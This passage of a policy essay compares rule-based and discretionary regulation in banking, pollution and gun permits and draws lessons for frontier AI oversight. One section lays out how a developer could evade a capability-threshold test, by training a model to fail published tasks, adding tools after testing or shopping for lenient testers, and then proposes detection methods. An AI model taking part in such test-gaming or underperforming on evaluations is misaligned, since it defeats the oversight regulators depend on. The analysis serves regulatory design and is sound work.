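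The estimate depends on an assumption about how bank sizes would have been distributed without the Act, and it is net of any benefit a bank gets from complying. Even so, critics of rules can point out that a cost of less than half a percent was enough to distort behaviour. Supporters can answer that the distortion was confined to banks that would have ended up within about 10% of the threshold, and that a bank that stays at $9.9 billion has not cheated anyone because, unlike Lehman, it really is the size it reports.

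Other rules cost more. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used a similar method on American companies that kept the value of their publicly held shares below the thresholds for disclosure and governance rules. They estimated that these rules cost the median company a total of 4.1% of its market value. That is about ten times the burden of a permanent cost of 0.41% of profits, which would lower a company's value by roughly 0.41%.

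### Do vague standards do better?

For decades, American accounting rules treated a lease as a purchase made with borrowed money if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, so a manager who wanted to keep the debt off the books could sign a lease for 74%. Under the international standard, the test was whether the lease covered "the major part" of that life.

Under the international wording, the same manager could leave the lease unchanged and argue that 70% of an asset's life isn't the major part of it. Vague wording may change how firms avoid a rule without stopping them. Either way, an auditor could have trouble correcting the accounts, because the first lease passes the test and the second depends on a judgement the manager will defend. Lehman used both methods when it added bonds to its deals and relied on its own reading of "substantially all".

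The vaguer standard does have one advantage. A manager who signs a 74% lease under the American rule knows that the debt will stay off the books. Under the international standard, the manager can't be sure that an auditor or a court will accept the argument for leaving it off, so a cautious one may record the debt.

But a vague standard creates the same uncertainty for honest firms as for firms like Lehman. Honest firms can follow a precise rule without fearing that a court will later disagree with their judgement.

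A vague standard probably restrains firms better when somebody capable will challenge their judgement. If auditors or officials are too weak to do so, a firm can interpret the standard in its own favour, which is cheaper than redesigning anything.

### How a developer could evade a hacking test

The cases above suggest several ways to get round the invented rule that limits a released model to 20 of 100 published hacking tasks.

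Gun makers gave up bayonet mounts easily because few rifle buyers needed them. The AB-10 was legal but still took the TEC-9's 32-round magazines. In much the same way, if the annexed procedure tests a model without extra software, a developer could release one that scores 15 on its own and separately sell tools that lift it to 40. Officials could prevent this by testing each model with the best tools customers can get, just as the magazine limit dealt with firepower more directly than the list of features did.

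Lehman knew when investors would look. A developer could likewise pass the test in March and send customers a stronger version in April. Testers would have to check the version in use, on dates the developer doesn't know, to catch this. Lehman also kept looking for a favorable legal opinion until it found one. If developers may choose their own testers, they could try several laboratories and submit only the lowest score. The law should therefore either let the regulator assign the laboratory or require developers to hand over every result.

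A larger penalty for crossing the line also gives firms more reason to stay just under it. Some banks held back to avoid losing less than half a percent of their profits. A developer whose model scores 21 would lose the entire release, which could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would have a far stronger reason to get the score down to 20. Legislators could weaken that motive by adding duties gradually, such as extra monitoring above 10 tasks and limits on customers above 15. This would create more lines to argue over, but less would depend on each one.

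No list of repairs will cover everything, so the law could also forbid developers from arranging a model or its testing mainly to get under the limit. This ban would bring back some of the vagueness that rules are supposed to remove, and officials would have to prove the developer's purpose, probably from internal messages like McDade's. But it would apply only to developers who came close to the limit by unusual means. *Cargill* suggests that legislators would have to write the ban into the statute, because American courts may not let an agency add it later.

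### What evasion would look like in release data

Bunching just below a limit is the obvious sign of evasion, but it is harder to interpret when the rule is a ban. If a rule bans the release of models that score above 20 and none are released, developers may simply be obeying. It would be more suspicious if too many models scored just below the limit. Suppose that 13 models score between 11 and 20, and 12 of them score between 16 and 20 (invented figures). If both halves of the range were equally likely, chance would put at least 12 models in the upper half less than once in 500 times. Researchers should also check whether the pattern existed before the rule, since models may be passing through that range as they improve. Similarly, the fact that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a sign of evasion of a compute threshold set at that level unless many of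 them stopped just short of it.

Comparing scores on published and secret tasks would be more revealing. Suppose a model completes 19 of the 100 published tasks and 38 of 100 secret tasks of the same difficulty. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 times. Testers could also compare each model's score on the day it passed with its score a month after release. A rise would resemble Lehman's bonds coming back after the end of the quarter, but ordinary improvements would explain some rises, and developers should have a chance to show that they did.

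With only a few dozen frontier releases a year, officials may learn more from one model's history than from statistics. They could require developers to keep test scores for the versions of a model they save during training. For example, a model's score on the published tasks might fall from 27 to 19 in its last week of training. If the developer had taught it to refuse hacking requests, its score on the secret tasks should fall too. If only the published score falls, the developer should have to explain the difference.

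## Do firms keep to standards they write themselves?

A developer can train its model to fail a test that the government has published. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by having each large developer choose its own tests and thresholds and keep to them, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves companies many of the same choices. Bank regulators took a similar approach in 2007, when they began letting large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Researchers can check how the banks used that freedom by looking at which loans later defaulted.

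### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the first international Basel accord, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its assets after weighting them for risk. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, however sound the company was, so a bank could earn more interest on a riskier loan without holding more capital.

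The second accord, Basel II, let a bank replace the fixed weight with its own estimate of risk. It works in stages:

1. The bank builds a model that estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year.
2. The supervisor examines the model, and the bank has to show that it has used it internally for at least three years.
3. A formula in the accord turns the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.
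4. The bank checks the model every year against actual defaults and adjusts it if the two disagree.

With standard values for the other inputs, the formula gives these results for a €100 million loan:

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0m |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6m |
| 1% | 92% | €7.4m |
| 2% | 115% | €9.2m |

Lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.5% saves the bank €1.8 million of capital. The same half-point cut from 2.5% to 2% saves only about €0.6 million, so a bank gains most by understating the risk of its safest-looking borrowers.

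Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 large ones adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model. They also reported estimates for the loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital.

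| Loans by the 45 banks | Bank's own model set the capital | Standard approach set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49% | 62% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates were too low for the loans where a low estimate saved them money, and about right or slightly too high for the others. The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks at once. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29% lower if it determined how much capital the bank needed. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

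Supervisors had approved all of these models. They probably would not have found falsified numbers, because the estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new approach. But the models underestimated defaults more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing outright fraud. They think that once the estimates determined capital requirements, banks had less reason to make their models respond to bad news about a borrower.

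The gap lasted through the recovery, so the surprise of the financial crisis probably doesn't fully explain it. Banks also charged more interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew the risk, although the interest figures cover only a small part of the sample. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues considered whether supervisors had caused the errors by making banks stick to approved models. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better, but the mismatch between capital and actual losses was worse under the advanced version, in which banks estimated more of the inputs themselves.

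Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the US. They compared the risk estimates that 15 banks reported for the same borrower in the same quarter, using 14,870 large loans that several banks had made jointly between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for each loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 points lower relative to the other lenders'. The effect was stronger for larger loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

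To test whether banks with little capital were simply more optimistic, Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time. A bank's estimates still fell relative to its peers' when its capital ratio fell. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks seem to have left out information that they used when setting interest. The comparison can't show which bank was right, because it compares banks' estimates with one another and not with actual defaults. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet officially determine their capital requirements. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reached the same main conclusion.

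Regulators responded with a crude rule that limits how much a bank can gain by underestimating its own risk. Under reforms agreed in 2017 and since phased in, a bank may still use its models, but they can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

### Northern Rock and the Financial Services Authority

Britain went further than most countries in trusting banks to apply broad goals. Its Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw banks and most other financial firms until 2013, built its rulebook around 11 principles, such as treating customers fairly. The FSA also had thousands of pages of detailed rules, many of them from EU law. According to Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, the FSA preferred principles because it thought detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable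 products, went out of date quickly, and encouraged firms to follow the letter of a rule rather than its spirit.

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that relied more on borrowing in financial markets than on savers' deposits. On 29 June 2007 its regulator, the FSA, told it that it could use its own risk models to calculate its capital requirements under Basel II. In July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend, partly because it expected to need less capital. The markets it borrowed from stopped lending in August, savers queued to withdraw their money in September, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The models did not cause the run, since Northern Rock ran out of funding before its borrowers defaulted in large numbers. But the episode shows how quickly a bank could decide to pay out capital that a favourable model had freed.

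The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. Euromoney's *FSA and Northern Rock another Martin Peters moment* lists the four main failings they found:

- Supervisors did not press the bank's managers about how its business model would cope with changing markets.
- The FSA's own managers did not check the quality of the supervisors' work.
- Too few people were supervising the bank.
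- The FSA did not try hard enough to use all the information it had about risk.

Supervisors had also kept no record of some key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. Eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock merited the lightest supervision available and extended the gap between the bank's major reviews from two years to three (The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*). The auditors' seven broad recommendations all concerned how the FSA supervised firms (Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

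### Were the principles or the supervisors at fault?

Black distinguishes what a rulebook contains from how officials behave. A regulator can adopt principles without doing the work they require, such as regularly arguing with firms about what a principle means, paying attention to results, and closely studying how firms manage themselves. Northern Rock was supposed to get "close and continuous" supervision, but Black writes that the monitoring was "remote and ad hoc" and that the rest of the FSA assumed the bank was under closer supervision than it was.

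The FSA applied a single principle, fair treatment of customers, very strictly to firms that sold products to the public. These firms had to test their own sales staff with undercover shoppers and produce evidence of fairness at every stage, from designing a product to handling customers after the sale. Some firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as proof, but the FSA rejected them because a customer can be happy with an unsuitable product that they don't understand. The share of its enforcement cases based on principles alone rose from 30% to 44% in a year. Black concludes that the problem may have been that the FSA was "not principles based enough" with the large banks.

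From this comparison, I think too little supervision caused most of the damage. The same regulator, using the same principles, was demanding with one group of firms and deferential with another. Black notes that detailed rules didn't do particularly well in the crisis either.

But the principles were partly to blame. If a rule had required a full review of every bank each year, the panel could not have stretched the gap between reviews to three years. A principle lets officials examine a bank more closely, but it also lets them examine it less closely without anyone noticing that a duty has lapsed. An earlier paper, *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), argued that this kind of regulation can help build trust between firms and officials but works only if some trust already exists. After the crisis, Sants said more bluntly that a principles-based approach doesn't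 work with people who have no principles.

Politics also helps explain the difference. Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that politicians had pressed the regulator for lighter regulation and had not asked whether it was examining banks' business models closely enough. London was competing with New York for large banks' business, while shops selling insurance to British households could not easily move abroad. Frontier developers look more like the large banks, because governments compete for their investment and fear falling behind other countries.

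After Northern Rock, the FSA kept its principles but changed how it supervised firms. It increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began interviewing candidates for senior jobs at banks. By January 2010 it had held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people. These changes show that a regulator can become stricter without rewriting its rulebook, but the FSA made them only after a bank had failed.

### A security duty that lasted ten months

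US telecom regulators tried to combine a broad duty with plans that companies would write themselves. In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecom companies. The hackers collected call records, listened to some conversations of senior political figures, and reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

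In January 2025, days before its Democratic majority ended, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. That duty took effect at once. The commission also proposed that carriers write plans for managing cyber risk, keep them up to date and certify every year that they had done so. Like SB 53, the proposal would have required a plan and left most of its contents to the company.

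The commission voted two to one that November to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Its Republican majority said the ruling had misread the 1994 law, which concerned wiretaps on a carrier's equipment and not the security of whole networks. It also called the ruling ineffective and preferred to work with the carriers, which had agreed to fix known flaws faster, tighten access to their systems and share more information about threats. Trade associations for the carriers had asked for the reversal. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, objected that handshake agreements would not stop hackers backed by a foreign state.

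The legal objection was serious, because a wiretap law is a weak basis for a general cybersecurity duty. The episode shows how fragile a duty is when it depends on an agency's reading of an old statute. SB 53 is safer in this respect, because only legislators or a court could remove its duties. The carriers never had to write certified plans, so the episode can't show whether such plans would have worked. The promises the carriers made instead are hard to check, because without a published plan or an annual certificate, outsiders have little to compare with what the carriers do.

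### How AI developers score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

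These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero because it didn't explain how, and it would have good reason to keep those details from thieves. OpenAI's high score likewise reflects what it published. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting each commitment, in a form others can verify.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the commitments in 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. Most frameworks didn't state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or say clearly which model capabilities would make it pause development.

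A company can score low here without breaking its word, because it may be fully following a weak framework. The criteria also reward practices from older industries that may not suit AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, mixes both kinds of evidence in its *AI Safety Index*. Its reviewers graded eight companies in the winter 2025 edition, none higher than a C+.

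Deadlines are easier to check than quality, and some companies have missed deadlines they set themselves. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said it would issue a revised version within three months, but it didn't do so until August. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Google treated the early version as an experiment and maintained that it had kept its commitments, so much of the dispute was about what counts as a release.

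Companies can also change a promise before it binds them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A company may therefore have a record of kept promises only because it removed the ones it expected to break. Anyone scoring compliance should look at old versions of each framework as well as the current one.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first prominent accusation under it came within weeks. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that under the framework this classification required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users or hiding what it could do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

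OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026.

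OpenAI may well have been describing what it originally meant. But a company that writes a promise, interprets it and runs the tests that decide whether it applies has a good deal of control over whether it is found to have kept it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. California could read safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the level of detail in frameworks is one of the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

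Even a clear breach might be hard to prove, because the Attorney General would need the developer's internal test results. A successful case could bring in at most $1 million per violation. A public finding that the developer had broken its own safety promises would probably cost it more than the fine, especially with business customers.

### The European Commission's first months

The European Commission does not appear to have publicly opened or closed a formal case against a frontier developer since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The clearest official action so far is the AI Office's requests for information that month. Such a request does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, but the company can be fined for ignoring it or answering it falsely.

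We can't conclude much from four months without a case. The Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company before it can impose a fine, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Officials may also have persuaded a company to change something without opening a formal case, as bank supervisors often do. If the Commission publishes neither cases nor a summary of its informal requests, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its supervision is working out of public view or failing as it did at Northern Rock.

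### What would show that frameworks change conduct?

The most convincing evidence would be a decision to follow the framework that put the developer at a disadvantage. For instance, records might show that a model was ready for release on 1 March, that a test crossed a threshold in the framework on 3 March, and that the company then spent six weeks adding a safeguard it had not planned. Officials would need several such cases, because a company might publicise the one occasion when it waited and not mention those when it didn't. They should also ask what the company would have done without the framework, since it may have wanted the safeguard anyway to protect its reputation.

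Regulators could borrow the method of the bank studies and compare two assessments of the same model, one by the developer and one by outside testers with equal access. Honest testers will sometimes disagree, but the developer should be the more lenient in only about half of those cases. If they disagreed about eight models and the developer gave the milder assessment every time, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than 1 in 250. A gap that grew when a rival was about to release a competing model would be more worrying still, much as banks reported lower risk when they were short of capital.

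In the German study, banks estimated risk fairly well when nothing depended on the answer. As a further check, regulators could therefore ask developers to assess some models they have no plans to release, such as old versions or other companies' open-weight models. If a developer's testers regularly find dangerous abilities in those models but miss them in its own new ones, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

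## Does expert judgement find more danger than fixed procedures?

Government evaluators have no model to sell, so they have less reason than a developer's own testers to overlook a dangerous ability, but they still have to find it. Supporters of discretion often argue that experienced officials notice signs of danger that no written procedure mentions. An inspector who is free to choose which sites to visit can return to a factory where they noticed an odd smell last week, instead of going to the next address on a fixed list. Economists working in India have estimated the value of that freedom.

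### Factory inspections in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat has strict limits on industrial pollution, but its Pollution Control Board can't visit every plant as often as its own rules prescribe, so officials choose where to send inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the board to test those choices. From August 2009 they randomly divided 960 plants into two groups of 480. The board went on inspecting both groups as it saw fit. In one group it also doubled the inspection rate with extra visits, which the researchers assigned to plants at random.

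Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) explains that the officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a report came from and responded to similar findings in much the same way in both groups. This matters because the experiment would have shown nothing about inspections if officials had ignored the extra reports.

Doubling the inspections had little effect. When the researchers took their own readings at the end, about 61% of those from comparison plants were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised that share by less than four percentage points, and even that gain was statistically uncertain. The share of readings below twice, five times or ten times the limit barely changed, so the extra visits seem to have moved a few plants just inside the limit without affecting the worst polluters.

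The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. This matters because officials rarely pursued a plant that was only slightly over the limit. At any given stage, they left a plant alone about 85% of the time when its last reading was legal, and about 70% of the time even when that reading was more than five times the limit.

Officials also seem to have known things that were not in their files. In the year after the experiment, they inspected comparison plants more often if the researchers' readings had been high, although nobody had shown them those readings. A plant at more than five times the limit got about 0.67 more inspections than a similar plant within the limit, against an average of 1.4. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the board's own recent readings. The officials may have heard complaints from neighbours or known which managers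 cut corners.

Because officials kept choosing some inspections in both groups, the experiment did not directly compare a board with discretion to one without. The researchers therefore built a model of how officials choose plants and how plants respond, and estimated it using the experiment. They then simulated assigning every inspection at random, and found that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

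Officials achieved this with very poor information. By the supplement's main estimates, they could detect less than 2% of the variation in pollution that the model's other factors left unexplained. But they relied heavily on what they had when choosing where to inspect. Half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the model, running pollution equipment cuts a plant's emissions by roughly half, so an inspection that gets a plant at ten times the limit to run its equipment removes ten times as much pollution as one that does the same for a plant at the limit.

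The threefold advantage is over a lottery, which is about the weakest fixed procedure possible. Officials more often inspected plants that were large, in dirty industries or producing a lot of waste water, and a formula could do the same. Their response to readings they had never seen suggests that they would still beat a formula, but the study doesn't show by how much. Random inspections were still useful because they let the researchers find out how good the officials' choices were, which the board could not have learned from the plants its officials had picked.

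### Water penalties in California

Officials can also use their knowledge when they decide how severely to punish a violation. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied wastewater treatment plants in California, where nine regional boards enforce discharge limits. The plants report most violations themselves. Board staff calculate a penalty from the seriousness of the violation, then adjust it for factors such as the plant's record and ability to pay. Between 2009 and 2015, the boards changed the staff's figure in 24% of cases.

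Two plants that commit the same violation can therefore pay very different amounts. Kang and Silveira asked whether this was because regulators had different priorities or because the plants had different compliance costs. In the mid-2000s California introduced a new computer system for tracking violations and a statewide office to support enforcement. Penalties rose and violations fell. Kang and Silveira used the plants' responses to estimate what it cost each kind of plant to comply, and then worked out which priorities would explain the regulators' penalties.

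Most of the disparity came from the plants' costs. If every plant had faced a regulator with the same middling priorities, the spread of penalties would have shrunk by only 11%, and even that fall was not statistically significant. Kang and Silveira then simulated regulators with less freedom, and a "green" regulator who had full freedom, valued clean water very highly and found penalties cheap to impose:

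| Simulated change | Average violations | Average penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty schedule for every plant | −6% | +1% |
| Each plant pays a fixed amount per violation | −6% | +16% |
| "Green" regulator everywhere | −51% | +77% |

The uniform schedule would cut violations by 6% with hardly any rise in penalties, but large plants and those that pose a high threat to water quality would violate more often, while less important plants would violate less. A schedule tailored to each plant could achieve the same 6% reduction with 2.5% less in penalties. That saving is modest, and fines are only partly a cost to society because the state receives the money. The fixed amount per violation does worse because it stops regulators from penalizing a plant's first few violations lightly and later ones much more heavily. It would need penalties about 10% higher to keep violations at their actual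 level.

These results support discretion less strongly than they seem to. The model assumes that regulators know the range of costs each plant might face and choose the best penalties for their own priorities. Under that assumption, a law that removes options can only make regulators do worse by those priorities. The study therefore assumes that discretion helps the regulator and estimates how much.

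The study also doesn't show whether the regulators' priorities matched the public's. The regulators treated violations in richer counties as more harmful, which might reflect what residents wanted or a greater fear of influential residents. Corruption or laziness could account for at most 51% of violations, and only if it explained the whole difference between the real regulators and the green regulator. Kang and Silveira call the assumptions behind this figure extreme, but it shows that the regulators' motives could matter much more than the form of the penalty.

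California's boards did not have complete discretion, either, because the law sets a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious violation and for repeated lesser ones. Treves, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?*, concluded that the success of such a policy depends partly on how closely officials carry it out as intended.

### Why Congress took a choice away from bank supervisors

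American bank supervisors have sometimes failed to act even when they had good information, unlike Gujarat's officials, who acted on the little they had. A wave of failures in the 1980s cost the country's deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion, according to *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The GAO also reviewed how supervisors had handled troubled banks and found that in 37 of 72 cases they could and should have acted more strongly. It reported in *Bank Supervision* (1991) that banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used the strongest measures available. The GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force supervisors to act when they found particular unsafe practices.

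Congress passed a version of this idea the same year. Under prompt corrective action, supervisors must place each bank in one of five categories according to its capital, and take harsher steps as the capital falls. A bank had to pass several tests. The simplest compared its capital with its total assets, and worked roughly like this in the 2008 crisis:

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
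|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some kinds of borrowing |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Supervisors may force it to sell shares, merge or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Supervisors normally take control of the bank within 90 days |

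The law was meant to stop supervisors from giving a failing bank one more chance. The owners of a bank with almost no capital have a strong motive to gamble, because they keep the profit if a risky loan pays off and the insurance fund bears most of the loss if it doesn't. A supervisor who waits may hope the bank recovers, or may not want to be the official who closed a local bank. State examiners give milder ratings to banks in places with high unemployment, which suggests that supervisors do feel this kind of pressure.

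### Capital fell too late

The 2008 crisis was the law's first serious test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of three federal agencies, who audit the supervisors, found that supervisors had generally followed the capital rules and closed the weakest banks promptly. The rules also helped to stop failing banks from taking excessive risks. But of the 489 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010, 291 failed.

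GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through it. This comparison leaves out the banks that survived, some of which may have raised capital because of the law. Still, Congress had hoped early closure would keep the losses small.

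Capital was a late signal because a bank can take a long time to record losses on bad loans. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital, and $7 million of the loans will never be repaid. Until it records the loss, it reports capital of 8% and counts as well capitalised. Once it does, it has $1 million of capital and $93 million of assets, or about 1.1%, and falls straight into the lowest category, leaving no time for the rule's gentler steps in between.

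Examiners had usually noticed the danger much earlier. According to the inspectors general, examiners' concerns about a bank's loans and management were the leading signs that it would get into trouble. The GAO found that more than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list beforehand, for more than a year on average. In this sense expert judgement found more danger than the fixed procedure. But 61% of the banks on the problem list never became undercapitalised. Some of these may have been false alarms, and supervisors may have put other banks right in time.

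The supervisors often did little to follow up their warnings. The GAO found that in many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before a bank failed or became subject to the capital rules. The inspectors general found that most supervisors imposed formal orders before a bank became undercapitalised, but usually after its finances had begun to decline. The GAO and the inspectors general knew which banks had failed, which makes the right moment to act look more obvious than it was. But supervisors had found it hard to restrain profitable banks in the 1980s too.

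Another section of the 1991 law let supervisors intervene earlier, against poor management or risky lending at a bank that still had enough capital, but left the decision to them. Most of the agencies rarely used this power and preferred more flexible tools. The inspectors general and the GAO both wanted to turn some of what examiners had learned into rules. The inspectors general suggested adding fixed triggers for warning signs such as very fast growth, heavy concentration in one kind of loan and reliance on funding that could disappear quickly. The GAO recommended that supervisors consider earlier triggers, after finding that measures of loan quality and ready cash helped to predict which banks would fail.

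### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors made a similar mistake with Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies. It had put much of their deposits into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it leave many of those losses out of its reported capital, so it never triggered prompt corrective action and still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023.

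The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own conduct that April. The review found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also described a culture in which supervisors were unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers, according to PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023).

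The Federal Reserve partly blamed weaker standards after a 2018 law and a policy change that made supervisors less assertive. A critic at the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, thought inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises mattered more than the 2018 law, but accepted that the bank's managers and supervisors had both failed. On either account, tougher rules on ready cash might have helped, and so might supervisors who followed up their warnings. Better detection of problems would have helped less, because the bank already had many warnings it had not dealt with.

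### Gun permits and violent crime

Officials who decide on gun permits judge people rather than factories or banks. Until *Bruen*, a few states still let them refuse applicants at their discretion. That discretion left room for bribery, but it may also have kept guns from some dangerous people. Most states had already replaced it with fixed conditions through "right-to-carry" laws.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, compared each state that adopted a right-to-carry law with a weighted mix of other states whose crime had followed a similar path beforehand. They estimated that violent crime was 13 to 15% higher ten years after adoption than it would have been without the law. Doucette, McCourt and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Changes to Concealed-Carry Weapons Laws on Fatal and Nonfatal Violent Crime*, used a similar method and found that gun assaults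 rose by an average of 9.5% over the first ten years.

Neither figure measures how well officials picked out dangerous applicants, because right-to-carry laws also put many more guns on the street, where thieves can steal them and arguments can turn into shootings. If officials had refused the same number of people by lottery, crime might have been just as low. The Gujarat study compared officials' choices with a lottery, but nobody has done this for gun permits.

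Doucette and colleagues also found that the harm was clearest where the new law lacked certain safeguards, such as a ban on permits for people convicted of violent misdemeanours (lesser crimes such as minor assaults). A clerk can apply that ban by checking a criminal record. A rule can therefore cover some of what a careful official would look for, though an official might also hear about threats that never led to a conviction.

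The estimates are uncertain because states chose when to change their laws, and crime rose and fell for many other reasons, including the crack epidemic of the 1980s and 1990s. Research from the 1990s found that right-to-carry laws reduced crime. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the evidence couldn't settle the question. Later studies have more years of data and mostly point towards harm, but they still depend on choosing the right comparison states.

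### What AI evaluators would need

Some supporters of AI supervision look to banking for a model. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervisors often use their power effectively even when they are not very accountable, and the LessWrong post *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* says finance is a more informative comparison than nuclear power. But the banking record suggests that skill alone won't be enough. Gujarat's officials had some private knowledge, saw hundreds of plants and could close the worst. Bank supervisors had better information than they did and plenty of experience, but too often did not use their powers while a bank was making money.

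AI evaluators have reasonable access to some models before release, but they can't be sure of finding every serious flaw, because a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite the long testing beforehand. Even careful testers can miss such flaws, so an expert report that finds none is weak evidence that a model is safe.

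Evaluators could measure how much their judgement adds by running a small version of the Gujarat experiment. For each new model, one team would run a fixed set of tests while another spent the same number of hours searching wherever it liked. Neither would see the other's results until both had finished. Suppose, as an invented example, that across ten models the open-ended search found six serious flaws that the fixed tests missed, and the fixed tests found only one that the search missed. Officials would then have good reason to pay for more open-ended searching. If the search found almost nothing new, the fixed tests would be the better choice, because they are cheaper and easier for a developer to challenge.

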